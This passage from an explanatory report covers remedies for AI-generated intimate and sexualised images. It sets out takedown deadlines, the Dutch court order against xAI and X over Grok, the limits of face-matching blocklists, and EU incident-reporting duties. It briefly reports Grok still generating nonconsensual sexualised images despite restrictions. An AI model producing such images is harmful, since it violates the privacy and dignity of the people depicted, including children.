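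The British, Irish and EU cases remain open, but Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded on 11 June that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the companies had by then added safeguards and begun proactively searching for the images, and he recommended that they do more to demonstrate that these measures work. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (2026) says the companies will report to him regularly on this, although he complained that he lacks the power to enforce the law effectively.

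### How quickly a depicted person can get help

| Route | What it covers | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Real or fake intimate images on platforms | 48 hours after a valid request |
| Notice under the EU's Digital Services Act | Any illegal content on a hosting service | A "timely" decision, with no fixed number of hours |
| Report under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content on user-to-user services | "Swiftly", once the service knows about it |
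| Data protection request in the EU or UK | Personal data an organisation holds, including ordinary photographs | One month, or up to three in complex cases |
| Court order | Whatever the judge orders, including future outputs | 30 days in the Dutch case against Grok |

The clearest deadline is in the United States, where since 19 May 2026 a platform that receives a valid request must remove a nonconsensual intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. Platforms should also let people track their requests, for example with a report number, according to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) from the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. The agency takes complaints about platforms that fail to comply and can seek $53,088 per violation. People who post such images can face criminal penalties, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

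The Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it. Victims may have to report a cropped copy separately because it is not identical to the original. According to National Law Review (2026), the FTC has advised platforms to use hashing to stop removed images from returning. Fingerprints would also catch resized copies. StopNCII, a British service, lets people compute a fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device and share only the fingerprint with participating platforms.

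The FTC has also written to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools and appeared to have no removal process, according to its press release. A removal duty protects the victim much less when the image is never posted on a platform.

In the EU, a platform must tell the person who reported an image what it decided. That person can appeal within the platform and then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days but cannot impose its decision. They can also complain to the national regulator. In Britain, Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints but uses them as evidence of how well a service complies.

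The travel agency's customer needs to make a data protection request, because her picture is not sexual. She can ask the agency for a copy of the data it holds about her, object to its use and demand its erasure. The agency can delete the picture from its website and logs, but not from subscribers' inboxes. It normally has to tell recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

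A court can also act on future pictures. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits sued xAI and X after concluding that regulators were too slow. The summonses were dated 24 February and the judgment 26 March, according to the heading of the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). The companies had to confirm in writing how they had complied or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Thirty days is quick for a lawsuit, but a picture can spread widely in an afternoon, and most victims have no organisation to sue for them.

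There is little evidence about removal times. The most specific figure Silverman reports comes from Oregon's justice department, which says that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study were still public a week or more after researchers identified them. That is about 30 images if the percentage refers to the 101 such images in the sample. The images date from before the 48-hour duty began, so the figure does not measure how well platforms now comply.

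### Can a generator refuse to depict one person?

A provider cannot promise a victim that no generator will depict her again, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its safeguards. The provider can make its own service much less likely to depict her, but every method has gaps.

A provider can easily block a person's name, but a user can misspell it or upload her photograph instead. Removing her pictures from the training data does not help much either, because an image editor can alter a face that was not in that data. The provider would need face matching to recognise her in uploads and finished pictures. She registers several photographs, and software turns them into a template, a list of numbers that describes her face. The software then compares every new face with the template and blocks those that are similar enough.

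False matches increase with the number of people who register. Suppose 10,000 people register, and the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons. The software compares each new face with all 10,000, so about 9.5% of unregistered people would match someone on the list. If half of the image service's 100,000 daily pictures contain one face, the software would wrongly block almost 4,800 pictures a day. A stricter threshold, with one false match in 10 million comparisons, would reduce this to about 50 but would miss more real matches, for example when the registered person is in profile or poor light.

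Protecting the few people who registered reduces everyone's privacy, because the service must scan all the faces in its users' images. Under EU data protection law, face templates used to identify people are sensitive data. People who register can give explicit consent to the scan, but the strangers in other people's photographs have not consented. A leaked list would also expose its members, many of whom may have registered because someone had abused them.

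A service can avoid the list by refusing to edit any photograph of a real person without that person's approval. The user could take a live selfie, which the software would compare only with the uploaded photograph and then delete. This protects people who have never heard of the service, but it requires biometric data from anyone who wants to edit a picture of themselves, and everyone in a family photograph would have to approve the edit.

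A platform that also hosts the original photographs has a simpler option. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that 35 American attorneys general asked X in January to let users stop the Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their images. X would not need to recognise faces, because it knows which account posted a photograph. But someone could still save the picture and upload it from another account, and the setting would not help people who do not use X.

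Protecting only some people can require more information about them than protecting everyone. The Dutch order protects people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, interprets the order to mean that Grok cannot offer the undressing function anywhere, because Grok does not check where victims live. Disabling the function for everyone would be easier than checking addresses and would require no personal data.

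### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices products) in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

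The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before repairing the system, but switching the system off does not destroy that evidence.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice the duty appears to begin in December 2027 or August 2028. Several other EU reporting duties already apply:

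| Incident | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider to market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Not yet in practice |
| Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Model provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
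| Serious incident with a medical device | Manufacturer to national device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
| Personal data breach that may put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | Yes |
| Suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, found by a hosting service | Host to police or courts | Promptly | Yes |

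If a head-scan tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, the manufacturer may already have to report the death under medical device law. Its later duty under the AI Act will be narrower than the one in the table, because Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The image service would have to notify the data protection authority if a hacker stole customers' photographs from its logs, but usually not if one user made a fake nude.

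Many other harmful outputs fall under no reporting duty. An ordinary image generator is not high-risk, so Article 73 would not have required a report about Grok's pictures, although Grok's developer might have had to report them to the AI Office if the underlying model posed systemic risk. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Reuters test, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary relies on the journalists' findings, so the monitor is little help in finding harms that nobody has investigated.

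These rules do not require the travel agency to notify any authority about the hotel picture with the invented pool. The agency should still tell the generator's provider, because other agencies may be sending out pictures with the same fault.
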